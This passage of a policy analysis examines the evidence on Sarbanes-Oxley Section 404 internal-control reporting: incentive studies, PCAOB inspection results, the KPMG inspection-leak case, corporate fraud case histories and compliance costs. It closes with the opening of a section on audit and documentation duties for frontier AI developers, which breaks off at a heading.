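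According to *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's summary of the study, companies that had reported weaknesses before a restatement were 5 to 10 percent more likely to face a class-action lawsuit afterward than those that had not. They were also 15 to 26 percent more likely to replace top managers, 6 to 9 percent more likely to change auditors, and about 6 percent more likely to face SEC action, although the evidence for the last is weaker. The comparison adjusts for the size and length of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction to the restatement. The pattern held even among companies with signs of deliberate misreporting.

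The researchers' explanation is that an executive who has reported a weakness can't plausibly claim later not to have known about it, while one who certified effective controls can still say the error was a surprise. The certifications were supposed to remove this excuse, but executives who report no weaknesses still seem to have it.

Other explanations are possible. Directors may reasonably have replaced managers who reported a weakness but failed to fix it in time to avoid a restatement. Companies that reported early may also have had worse problems that the researchers couldn't measure.

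The comparison also covers only companies that restated, so it leaves out those that reported a weakness, repaired it and never had to restate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with an unrepaired weakness has a 10 percent chance of restating, and that repairing the weakness cuts this to 5 percent. Suppose also that a company that restates has a 20 percent chance of being sued if it had not reported the weakness and a 28 percent chance if it had.

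| | No repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2.0% chance of a lawsuit | 1.0% |
| Reports the weakness | 2.8% | 1.4% |

A company is safer reporting a weakness and fixing it than hiding it and doing nothing. But whether or not it fixes the weakness, it does better by not reporting it. It does best to fix the weakness before year end, so that it need not appear in the control report. The weaknesses investors most need to hear about are those a company can't fix in time, perhaps because it needs accountants it can't hire quickly, and these are the ones it has a reason to persuade itself and its auditor aren't material.

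### Repairs that nobody counts

Defenders of Section 404 can reply that a study of restating companies covers only the mandate's failures. When a company fixes a weakness before it causes an error, researchers have no restatement to count.

The reply is sound but limited. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each has weak controls that will lead to a material misstatement unless repaired. If half repair their controls in time and 17 of the other 50 give warning before they restate, a researcher will find that 34 percent of restating companies gave warning. If none repair their controls and 34 of the 100 give warning, the share is the same. The mandate prevented 50 misstatements in the first case and none in the second. A low share of warnings is therefore evidence against Section 404's value as a warning to investors, but not against its value in getting companies to fix their controls.

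Companies repair many of the weaknesses they report. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses through 2006, in which 59 percent corrected the problem within a year and 30 percent were still reporting the same weakness three years later. He also cites research showing that earnings quality rose after companies corrected a weakness. Many of these repairs were therefore probably more than new paperwork.

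If such repairs prevent many errors, companies under the mandate should misstate their accounts less often than similar exempt companies. The comparisons with exempt companies support this prediction for Section 404 as a whole, but not for the auditor's attestation by itself.

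## Inspections, working papers and cases of failed controls

Most of the threshold studies found that the auditor's attestation did not improve small companies' accounts. One possible reason is that auditors often did the control audit badly. PCAOB inspectors can check this because they read the auditor's working papers, which record what the audit team tested and concluded. Investors never see these papers, and researchers rarely do.

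### What inspectors found in 2010 and 2011

In 2010, PCAOB inspectors reviewed parts of 309 audits that covered both internal controls and financial statements, done by eight US firms and mostly for fiscal 2009. *Observations from 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (PCAOB, 2012) reports that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on controls in 46 of them (15 percent). Inspectors found less serious faults in another 50 control audits, so nearly a third had some fault. In the 2011 inspections, the share without enough evidence rose to about 22 percent. The Accountant, a trade publication, reports that the PCAOB's later alert on control audits described similarly high levels in the following years.

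Many of the failures involved reviews by managers, such as a finance chief's monthly comparison of results with the budget. One audit team tested such a review by reading meeting notes to confirm that the right people had attended and discussed certain balances. The notes were evidence that the meetings took place, but not that anyone there would have noticed an error. Other teams only asked the reviewer about the work or looked for a sign-off. One team decided that a control worked even though the control had missed an error above the team's own materiality threshold.

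Some teams tested important controls in the middle of the year and then, up to six months later, only asked whether anything had changed. Others relied on computer reports without checking that they were complete. A team that did this at the pump company would never notice the missing warehouse.

The PCAOB named four likely causes: auditors had misapplied the top-down approach of Auditing Standard No. 5, firms had lost staff and overloaded those who remained, training was inadequate, and audit teams communicated poorly with their computer specialists. The first cause suggests that some auditors used the new standard's discretion to make their work easier. A broad management review is convenient to test because it seems to cover many accounts at once, but some teams never checked whether it was precise enough to address the risks they had identified. Inspectors identified these causes partly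 by talking to the audit teams and their firms' leaders, who were probably more willing to blame training than to admit to pressure from clients over fees.

In 39 of the 46 audits, the auditor also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts. Auditors who conclude that controls work can test fewer transactions, so a careless control audit can also leave the accounts less thoroughly checked. This may help explain why Bhaskar and her co-authors found lower-quality reporting at small companies with both audits. But careless teams might have checked the accounts badly even if they had not relied on the controls.

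Inspectors were judging the auditor's evidence, and the PCAOB stressed that these findings did not mean the companies' controls were weak or their accounts wrong. A company may have good controls that its auditor never tested properly.

### Who finds weaknesses and how clients grade them

In *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (2011), Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham used data that audit firms supplied from their own files for the first years of Section 404. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the deficiencies that companies had not repaired by year end, usually by testing controls. An ordinary audit of the accounts involves less of this testing, so it would probably have missed many of these deficiencies.

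Clients also tended to rate deficiencies as less severe than their auditors did. The SEC found few cases in which management and the auditor publicly disagreed, perhaps in part because auditors usually persuaded clients to accept the more severe rating before publication.

Bedard and Graham's results are some of the best evidence that auditors contribute something managers don't. But the three-quarters figure probably overstates this contribution because it excludes deficiencies that companies found and fixed earlier in the year. Managers who knew that an auditor would soon test nearly everything under Auditing Standard No. 2 also had less reason to search hard themselves.

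It is still puzzling that auditors found so many deficiencies while the threshold studies found no improvement in the accounts. Perhaps most of these deficiencies would never have led to a material error. The data on auditors' findings can't settle this, because they don't show what would have happened without the auditors.

### Whether inspections improved control opinions

The PCAOB's inspectors paid more attention to control audits from 2010. McCallen and her co-authors, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, link this to regulators' concern that companies had become less careful about controls between 2005 and 2009. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) tested whether the inspections changed what auditors reported.

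Inspectors criticized some audit firms' control work more than others', and more in some years than in others. The study used these differences, comparing each firm with itself over time and allowing for changes that affected all firms in a given year. If inspections matter, a firm that receives more criticism should change its behavior more than its competitors do.

DeFond and Lennox found that after inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's control audits, the firm issued more adverse control opinions. The firms also gave more of these opinions to clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, which suggests they were identifying clients with real problems and not simply criticizing more clients to protect themselves. Audit fees rose too, as we would expect if the firms were doing more work.

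This is good evidence that inspections do more than add paperwork. It concerns auditors' opinions, though, and a more accurate opinion need not lead to better accounts. DeFond and Lennox also studied a period when control audits had become lax and inspectors were finding basic faults. Further pressure on an audit firm that already tests controls properly might achieve much less.

### The latest inspection results

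For each large firm, the PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms, including those from the reports that the PCAOB released in August 2026.

| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
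|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

In its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), the PCAOB estimated a deficiency rate of 39 percent for 2024, down from 46 percent, across all the firms it inspected, including small ones. Many of the small firms' clients are exempt from the control audit, so much of that figure concerns audits of the accounts alone.

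The rates in the table are not directly comparable with the 15 percent for 2010, which counted only unsupported opinions on controls, but the reports on individual firms allow a closer comparison. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports serious faults in the control work in seven of the 56 audits that covered controls, and its *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports them in four of 55. The combined rate is about 10 percent, a clear improvement on 2010 and 2011, though for only two firms.

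Some of the faults are the same as before. In five of those 11 audits, the team tested a manager's review without evaluating what the manager had done. In another, a bank was supposed to review the risk ratings of loans across a set of lending units. It had not finished, and KPMG failed to take this into account when it tested the control.

PwC had not tested any control over one client's classification of its convertible debt as a long-term liability, and the classification was wrong. The company later restated its accounts for reasons unrelated to the inspection, and PwC revised its control opinion to include a material weakness.

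The rarity of restatements after inspections is weak evidence that the audit work inspectors found missing didn't matter. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, says that inspection findings rarely lead to restatements, and its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* counts only one from the 312 audits inspected in 2025. But the PCAOB explains that its inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but not its books.

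The sudden improvement in 2025 has also drawn suspicion. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14 to 17 percent instead of 8 percent. It puts the odds of such a large fall by chance at one in 14,000. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the 2024 improvement but none for 2025. It also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings.

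The post describes this as speculation, since the law keeps such challenges secret. Ernst & Young credits its results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply. Special treatment for the four biggest firms wouldn't explain that, but a generally more lenient regulator would. The 2025 figures are therefore too uncertain to show that control audits have suddenly become much better.

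Even in a normal year, these rates probably overstate how often audits in general go wrong. Of the 64 KPMG audits they reviewed, inspectors chose 48 because they looked risky, four because of particular topics, and only 12 at random. Within each audit, inspectors concentrate on the hardest areas.

The random selections should be more representative, but they are too few to be reliable. Across all firms in 2024, the PCAOB expected to find unsupported opinions in about 19 percent of random selections and 37 percent of risky ones. A year earlier the figures were 39 and 40 percent, so the failure rate apparently halved for random selections but hardly changed for risky ones. None of KPMG's 12 random selections failed in 2025, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 22 percent.

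### The dispute over testing hours

One audit committee member told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member said the company had not grown nearly that much and blamed evolving PCAOB requirements. Associations of auditors and finance executives also complained that inspectors were finding more low-level issues and demanding more documentation.

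PCAOB officials replied that the standard for control audits has not changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections has stayed consistent. The standard is indeed unchanged, but that doesn't answer the complaint. In 2012 and 2013 the PCAOB told auditors that much of their work under the standard was not good enough. An auditor who had checked for the reviewer's initials and now had to repeat the reviewer's analysis would spend far more hours meeting the same requirement.

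The second part is harder to accept as stated. The PCAOB cautions in its inspection reports that the inspection process "evolves over time", and its staff listed several changes for 2024, including procedures that inspectors now carry out on every audit they review.

The member's figures come from one company and one person, and they don't show how the auditor spent the extra 5,000 hours. The inspections corrected a real fault if the auditor used that time to find out how managers investigate odd results, but the complaint is justified if the time went into documenting trivial controls. GAO found no significant change in audit fees at 98 companies from 2019 to 2023, so any general increase probably came mostly before 2019, when inspectors were finding the worst faults.

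DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that at least some of the extra work was useful. As with the auditor's spare hour in the incentive model, its usefulness depends largely on whether inspectors reward neat documentation or difficult questions. In the public inspection reports, inspectors mostly criticize auditors for not asking how a review worked. But the reports list only what inspectors objected to, and anxious audit teams may also document a great deal that no inspector asked for.

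### Preparing for the inspector

KPMG used leaked inspection plans to improve its inspection results without improving its audits in general. According to the SEC's 2019 order against the firm, KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when it hired a PCAOB employee in 2015, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. A contact still at the PCAOB supplied more lists in 2016 and 2017. In 2016 KPMG staff used the leaked list to review selected audits again and improve the working papers before the files closed.

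Some of this was probably real audit work, and those clients may have got better audits. But KPMG's other clients did not, and surprise inspections are meant to influence their audits, because a firm that doesn't know which audits inspectors will choose has to do all of them properly. KPMG reported the leak to the authorities in 2017 after one of its partners raised the alarm, and later paid a $50 million penalty. The SEC also charged individuals, including the partner who had been in charge of audit quality for the whole US firm.

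The same order covered cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. Some auditors had shared answers, and some had altered a web link to lower the pass mark, so that a few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. KPMG would have recorded their training as complete. The PCAOB had named poor training as one cause of bad control audits, and a count of completed courses would not have revealed whether firms had fixed that problem.

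The PCAOB adopted stricter rules in 2024 on how audit firms supervise the quality of their own work, then proposed loosening them in 2026. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the changes would drop a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), published on June 9, set a July 9 deadline for public comments on the proposed amendments.

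The outside expert would have been paid by the organization under review, and so would have had some of the same incentive problems as an auditor. It might have produced only more reassuring documents. But KPMG's own head of audit quality was among those accused of exploiting the leaks, so there is a good case for having an outsider examine how a firm checks itself. The case is stronger when the PCAOB has fewer people to do this work.

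### Four companies

Case histories can show in much more detail than statistics how a control failed. But companies become case histories because something went badly wrong, and a clerk noticing a wrong date and fixing it is rarely written up. The following cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often controls work.

#### Macy's

In November 2024 the department store chain Macy's announced that a single employee had hidden about $151 million of delivery costs since late 2021. The employee understated the accruals for unpaid delivery bills and falsified the supporting documents. The hidden amount equaled roughly 3.5 percent of the about $4.36 billion of delivery costs that Macy's recorded over the period.

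Macy's reported effective controls while this was going on. Comparing an accrual with its supporting documents won't reveal a problem if the same person has falsified both. Staff can carry out this control on time, and an auditor who repeats it will get the same result.

Macy's said that the scheme had not affected its payments to vendors. It was therefore paying carriers more than it recorded as costs, and comparing the two totals would have exposed the gap without relying on the employee's documents. Macy's found the problem itself while preparing its quarterly accounts, nearly three years after it began, and then reported a material weakness. Controls are supposed to be good at catching this sort of fraud, in which a fairly junior employee conceals something.

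#### Archer-Daniels-Midland

Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), which trades and processes crops, had told investors to expect rapid profit growth from its Nutrition segment. ADM said it recorded sales between this segment and the rest of the company at roughly market prices. In January 2024 ADM put its chief financial officer on leave and disclosed an investigation into these sales. Its share price fell by about a quarter in a day. ADM then reported a material weakness and corrected the segment's figures.

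The SEC alleged in January 2026 that when ADM's Nutrition segment was going to miss its profit targets, executives shifted profit to it from other segments, for instance through rebates and price changes that an outside customer would not have received. ADM paid $40 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

Sales between two parts of the same company cancel out in its consolidated accounts, so checking ADM's total profit would have revealed nothing wrong. The relevant control required someone to judge whether an internal price was close to the market price, which can be hard to establish for a specialized ingredient. Someone on the accounting staff also had to be willing to tell senior executives that their price was wrong. An auditor can confirm that the company has a pricing policy and that the right person approved each adjustment, but it is much harder to test whether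 that person felt able to refuse.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG gave the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank clean opinions on both its accounts and its controls on February 24, 2023. Regulators closed the bank two weeks later, on March 10, the day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than the figure on its balance sheet, a gap nearly as large as its total equity of about $16 billion.

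Accounting rules allow a bank to carry such bonds at cost if it intends and is able to hold them to maturity. The notes to the accounts disclosed the bonds' lower market value, so a reader could work out how little equity the bank would have left if it had to sell them. Critics have argued that KPMG should have questioned whether the bank could hold the bonds to maturity. But the main failure was in managing the bank's risks, and Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting, which can be accurate even when a company is taking a terrible risk.

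According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the bank's own models showed that it had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk. Management responded by changing the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. This is a clear example of box-ticking, but no auditor had to give a public opinion on those controls.

#### HealthSouth

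The SEC alleged in March 2003 that HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its profits by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. Its staff knew that the auditors questioned only additions to property above a certain amount, so they kept their false entries below that amount. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

One of them, Weston Smith, held the job when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act began requiring executives to certify their companies' accounts. In August 2002 he threatened not to sign, but he gave in and signed. The following March he went to federal prosecutors and helped expose the fraud. He pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification.

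Auditors had not yet begun control audits, so the case is evidence only about personal certification. It partly supports the deterrence theory, since having to sign gave Smith a new reason to leave the fraud. The fraud had already continued through the tenures of several finance chiefs who did not have to sign such a statement. But Smith's first certification was false, and it misled investors who relied on it for another seven months. During that time the SEC also began investigating the chief executive's share sales, so Smith may also have been responding to that investigation.

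The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had certified the accounts too. Prosecutors charged him under the new law, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 after he blamed his subordinates for the fraud.

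## What compliance costs and who is paid for it

Companies that needed a control audit spent an average of about $2.3 million complying with Section 404 in the first year under Auditing Standard No. 5, according to an SEC survey of finance executives (2009). The median was about $1 million, and some very large companies pulled up the average. More than half of the cost was the companies' own staff time. Most of the rest went to auditors and advisers, who therefore have a financial stake in how much checking the law requires.

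### Four kinds of cost

The SEC invited 8,215 companies to take part in a survey in December 2008 and January 2009. About 35 percent did, compared with around 5 percent in most earlier surveys. Companies with a grievance might be more likely to reply, so the staff also drew a random sample of 500 companies and telephoned some of them to urge them to take part. Companies in this sample gave much the same answers as the others. The averages below cover companies subject to both the management assessment and the auditor attestation.

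| Average cost per company | Last year before AS 5 | First year after | Expected the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal staff time | $1,533,000 | $1,347,000 | $1,217,000 |
| Auditor's fee for the control audit | $821,000 | $652,000 | $584,000 |
| Outside advisers | $438,000 | $311,000 | $222,000 |
| Software, hardware, travel and similar | $162,000 | $138,000 | $126,000 |
| Total | $2,866,000 | $2,330,000 | $2,030,000 |

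The rows don't add up exactly to the totals, because some executives could estimate only some of the costs.

Companies don't usually record the staff time they spend on Section 404, so the SEC asked them to estimate the hours. The estimates averaged 11,131 hours in the first year after the change, and the SEC multiplied the hours by $121, an hourly rate for a junior accountant. This made staff time about twice as expensive as the control audit. At $50 an hour, the rate that Financial Executives International, an association of finance executives, had used in its own surveys, staff time would cost about $557,000, which is less than the audit. The SEC also didn't ask whether the hours came from new employees, people taken off other work or people with time to spare.

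The fee for the control audit is uncertain because auditors usually charge a single fee for the whole audit. Executives attributed about 35 percent of that fee to the controls, but they may have based this estimate on a quote from before their first control audit.

Technology often serves several purposes. Software that stops the pump company from recording sales before delivery protects its accounts, but it also prevents the company from billing customers for pumps that haven't arrived, and there is no correct way to split the software's price between the two. Advisers' fees should be easier to identify, but some executives couldn't put a figure on them either, so the SEC estimated the missing amounts from each company's assets.

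Of the executives' answers, the SEC could check only the total audit fee against public records. Executives reported an average of $1.76 million, while company filings showed $1.98 million, partly because the filings use a broader definition. So executives at least did not exaggerate their audit fees.

It is also debatable which costs belong to Section 404, because companies already had a legal duty to maintain adequate controls, as John Coates pointed out in his 2007 article. If the pump company hired an accountant in 2004 whom it should have hired years earlier, her salary is in one sense a cost of obeying the older law. But if the company would never have hired her without Section 404, then her salary is a cost of that section, and any errors she prevents are a benefit of it.

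### What Auditing Standard No. 5 saved

The average total cost fell by 19 percent in the first year under the new standard. More than half of the executives who answered a question about the 2007 reforms, which included new SEC guidance for managers, said the reforms had reduced costs.

Part of the 21 percent fall in the estimated fee for the control audit depends on executives' guesses about how much of the total audit fee went to controls. They attributed a smaller share to controls than before, while companies' total audit fees fell by only 7 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

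Companies were also getting better at complying, which would have cut costs under the old standard too. The SEC tried to separate the two effects by comparing companies with equal experience before and after the change.

| Public float and experience | Average cost before AS 5 | Average cost after |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to $150 million, first year | $755,000 | $760,000 |
| $50 million to $150 million, second year | $1,079,000 | $537,000 |
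| $50 million to $150 million, third year or later | $774,000 | $785,000 |
| Over $700 million, first year | $10,809,000 | $4,267,000 |
| Over $700 million, second year | $2,794,000 | $6,419,000 |
| Over $700 million, third year or later | $4,308,000 | $3,633,000 |

The large drop in first-year costs for big companies is misleading. Most companies in their first year before the change would have been in their second year after it, and companies in the second-year row still paid $6.4 million on average. They were probably an unusually expensive group. Companies in at least their third year give the most reliable comparison, because their costs had mostly leveled off. In that group, large companies paid 16 percent less after the change and small ones paid about the same. The new standard therefore probably saved large companies money, but the results for small companies are inconsistent.

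Cost figures alone can't show whether auditors used their new discretion well. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts, credit raters and other investors, and most said the benefits of Section 404 had not changed much over time. But they read only the published opinions. PCAOB inspectors found unsupported control opinions for fiscal 2009, which suggests that some of the savings came from auditors doing too little work.

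### Audit fees when an exemption ends

A 2025 GAO study followed 98 companies that lost their exemption from the control audit between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year the exemption ended. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay their auditor to examine the controls early. They rose by another $47,000 in the year after.

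GAO also compared audit fees at 96 exempt and nonexempt companies. After adjusting for revenue, it found that the nonexempt companies paid 19 percent more.

Companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, and growing companies need longer audits anyway. Adjusting for revenue removes some of this effect but doesn't account for changes such as a new foreign subsidiary or a complicated acquisition. GAO also warns that its samples are too small to represent public companies in general.

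Losing the exemption seems to have been more expensive in the early years. GAO cites a study in which audit fees rose by more than 50 percent at companies that became subject to the control audit between 2004 and 2007, compared with around 8 percent at companies already subject to it. McCallen et al. also found a 50 percent difference in fees, but among smaller companies and over a longer period.

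Neither of GAO's estimates includes the company's own work. A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. This is a forecast by a company that benefits from the exemption.

### A cost that grows more slowly than the company

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for small companies. If compliance cost every company $1 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.02 percent.

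Actual compliance costs rise with company size, but less than proportionally. In the SEC's survey, companies with public floats between $50 million and $150 million spent 0.79 percent of their assets on Section 404 in their first year of control audits, while companies above $700 million spent 0.14 percent. Among companies with at least four years' experience, the figures were 0.59 and 0.08 percent. Start-up costs had fallen by then, but the smaller companies still spent about seven times as large a share of their assets as the larger ones.

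In 2023, Protiviti, a consulting firm that sells help with Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, found that internal compliance costs rose with company size, according to GAO. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion reported average costs of $1 million to $1.3 million, and those above $10 billion reported about $1.8 million. Companies with ten or more locations spent more than twice as much as those with one, since each extra site can have its own staff and records.

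Section 404 costs weigh more heavily on small companies, but the SEC found that ordinary audit fees do too, so part of the burden is the general cost of being a small public company. Small companies also report weak controls far more often, so they may gain more from having someone check their controls.

### Share prices and avoidance

Share prices should in principle reflect every cost and benefit that investors expect, including those that companies don't record. In a 2007 study, Ivy Zhang examined share prices around the main events in the Act's passage. Because the Act covered almost every company listed in the United States, she used foreign markets to estimate how US shares would have moved without it. US shares did significantly worse than this estimate.

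In a critique published the same year, Christian Leuz, an accounting professor, questioned whether the Act had caused these losses. WorldCom's fraud came to light only weeks before Congress passed the Act, and other bad news about American companies could have pushed US shares down relative to foreign ones. Such overlapping news is a serious problem for any study of the Act's passage. Zhang's comparison of companies with longer and shorter postponements is more convincing, because bad news about the economy would have affected both groups.

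Companies' efforts to stay exempt are evidence of what their managers thought the requirement would cost. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) describes a 2009 study by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman that compared 806 companies below the $75 million public float threshold with 485 fairly small companies above it. The companies below the threshold cut investment, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second fiscal quarter, when the SEC's rules measure public float, so the law seems to have given some companies a reason to make that quarter look worse.

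Dharmapala measured how common such avoidance was. He collected public floats from annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and counted the companies at each size. He then fitted a smooth curve to the counts away from the $75 million threshold and used it to predict how many companies should have been just below the threshold. Before the Act, the prediction was about right. From 2003, the curve predicted 1,121 annual reports with floats between $66 million and $75 million, and there were 151 more.

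Almost all of this bunching occurred from 2003 to 2009. Its disappearance is odd if managers were avoiding audit fees, since McCallen and her co-authors found that from 2011 on, the extra fees were back to about their early level. Managers may have come to see more value in the attestation, or may have found it harder to hold down their float.

Estimating the cost of compliance from the bunching requires an assumption about how much avoidance costs. Suppose companies with a float of up to $76 million shrink to get below the $75 million threshold, while larger ones do not. For a company at exactly $76 million, shrinking by $1 million must cost about as much as complying. If replacing $1 million of shares with debt costs that company $30,000, complying costs about $30,000 too. If it costs $300,000, the same bunching implies a compliance cost of about $300,000.

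Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, made this conversion for thresholds at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. They took the cost of carrying too much debt from earlier research on corporate borrowing. They estimate that the median public company spends 0.9 percent of its operating earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) each year on stricter internal control. They put the total cost of all the rules they studied, including many disclosure requirements unrelated to Section 404, at 4.1 percent of the company's market value.

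Dharmapala argues that bunching alone can't reveal the cost of compliance, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. He still thinks that such modest bunching casts doubt on claims of a very heavy burden. The estimate by Ewens and his co-authors depends on companies avoiding the threshold mainly by replacing shares with debt, which is what their study found. If companies also cut investment, as Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found, the estimate covers only part of the cost of avoidance. Some managers may also have been avoiding scrutiny, so the amount they were willing to pay to stay below the threshold is not necessarily what compliance would have cost shareholders.

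### Whether the cost drove companies off the market

The number of domestic companies that report to the SEC fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The SEC argues in its 2026 proposal that growing reporting requirements contributed to the decline.

Ewens and colleagues find that Sarbanes-Oxley explains very little of the fall in new listings. They studied 21,066 private companies backed by venture capital, which are among the likeliest to sell shares to the public. Since 2000, an average of 0.95 percent of these companies have gone public each year. They estimate that the figure would have been 0.96 percent without the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements. The difference is small because many of the candidates were small enough to be exempt. Removing all the regulatory costs they measured would have raised the figure to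 1.4 percent, so those costs account for only 7.4 percent of the fall.

They also found that regulatory costs were not an important reason for public companies to go private, and note that Leuz had found little evidence that they were. One explanation is that a listed company has already paid the start-up costs and can't recover them by going private. The method works only where a rule has a threshold, so these results don't cover rules that apply to companies of every size, such as the executives' certifications.

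Exemption from the control audit can also be costly. GAO cites several studies of emerging growth companies that found investors demanded larger discounts on new shares or that the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Investors may have wanted compensation for uncertainty about the accounts. But these companies are also allowed to disclose less about executive pay and other matters, so the costs can't all be attributed to the missing control audit.

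### The business of checking controls

The Act bars audit firms from selling financial system design and internal audit services to the companies they audit, but it gives them a new source of income from auditing those companies' internal controls.

The ban also created work for other firms. A company that wants help documenting or testing its controls generally has to hire someone other than its auditor, such as a competing accounting firm or a specialist like Protiviti. The staffing company Robert Half set up Protiviti in 2002 with former Arthur Andersen employees.

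The SEC's survey identified 4,286 companies with control audits. If all of them spent as much as the average respondent, Section 404 cost them about $10 billion in the first year under the new standard. Auditors would have received about $2.8 billion of this and outside advisers about $1.3 billion.

Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, relays a *Financial Times* report that US accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees from the SEC's plans to ease the rules. That averages about $250,000 for each of the 1,596 companies that would no longer need the attestation, close to GAO's estimate of how much fees rise when a company loses its exemption.

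Internal auditors have a similar interest. The Institute of Internal Auditors opposes a New York Stock Exchange proposal to give newly listed companies up to five years to establish an internal audit department (Cohn, 2026, *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*). Newly listed companies may well need internal auditors most, but the Institute's members would also lose jobs if the proposal took effect.

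Companies have tried to make compliance work cheaper. Protiviti told GAO that internal costs for its clients and other respondents stayed roughly flat from 2016 to 2023, which it attributed to outsourcing and to moving routine work to countries with lower wages. Companies have also invested in automation, including artificial intelligence, which can raise costs at first because the auditor has to test each new system in its first year. Protiviti expects that costs may fall later, though it sells advice on making the change.

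These figures, like other data on hours and fees, contain almost no information about quality. Software that compares every sale with its delivery record is better than a person who samples three months of sales, but collecting signatures electronically just produces tidy paperwork faster.

The SEC's survey offers a little evidence on what compliance work involved. After the 2007 reforms, companies on average tested slightly fewer controls but kept slightly more documentation. They also increasingly organized their own testing so that the auditor could rely on it. AS 5 encouraged this change, but the change also fits Power and Cunningham's argument that companies favor controls that are easy to audit.

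### Benefits that managers and auditors report

Many of the executives who paid for compliance thought it had done some good. In the SEC's survey, 73 percent said Section 404 had improved their company's control structure, and 71 percent said it had made the audit committee more confident in the controls. Fewer said it had improved financial reporting (49 percent) or their company's ability to prevent and detect fraud (48 percent). Most saw no effect on investors' confidence or on the company's ability to raise capital.

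Many executives therefore seem to have believed that Section 404 improved controls without improving the accounts. Box-ticking compliance would look like this, although some of these companies may already have had accurate accounts. In an optional part of the survey, most executives judged that the costs outweighed the benefits. Executives at larger companies were less negative, and opinions improved after the 2007 reforms.

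Smaller surveys are more favorable. *Sarbanes Oxley Section 404 Work Looking at the Benefits* surveyed 171 chief audit executives and internal audit managers and identified control improvements that resulted directly from Section 404 work. GAO cites a 2023 survey in which 14 biotechnology executives thought the attestation made controls and accounts more reliable but saw smaller benefits for fraud detection and fundraising. Most respondents to Protiviti's surveys from 2019 to 2021 named better controls as one of the main benefits of the attestation.

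The people answering these surveys are usually judging their own work. The pump company's chief financial officer, who sees only a tidy file, could sincerely report that controls had improved. Internal auditors would find it awkward to say that the work that justifies their budget achieved nothing.

The SEC also doubted that executives could judge investors' confidence, which is partly why its staff interviewed the 30 users of financial statements. Most of them said the auditor's report added something to management's own report, because the prospect of an audit imposed discipline. But they didn't pay the fees directly. Finance executives would save money and effort if the SEC relaxed the rules, so when they credit Section 404 with better controls, their view deserves somewhat more weight than praise from auditors.

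## Documentation and audit duties on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the largest general-purpose AI models. California and the European Union now require them to document how they manage catastrophic risks, much as Section 404 requires public companies to report on their accounting controls. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow the practices they document. Illinois will require this from 2028, and Congress is considering a bill that goes further.

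### What California requires

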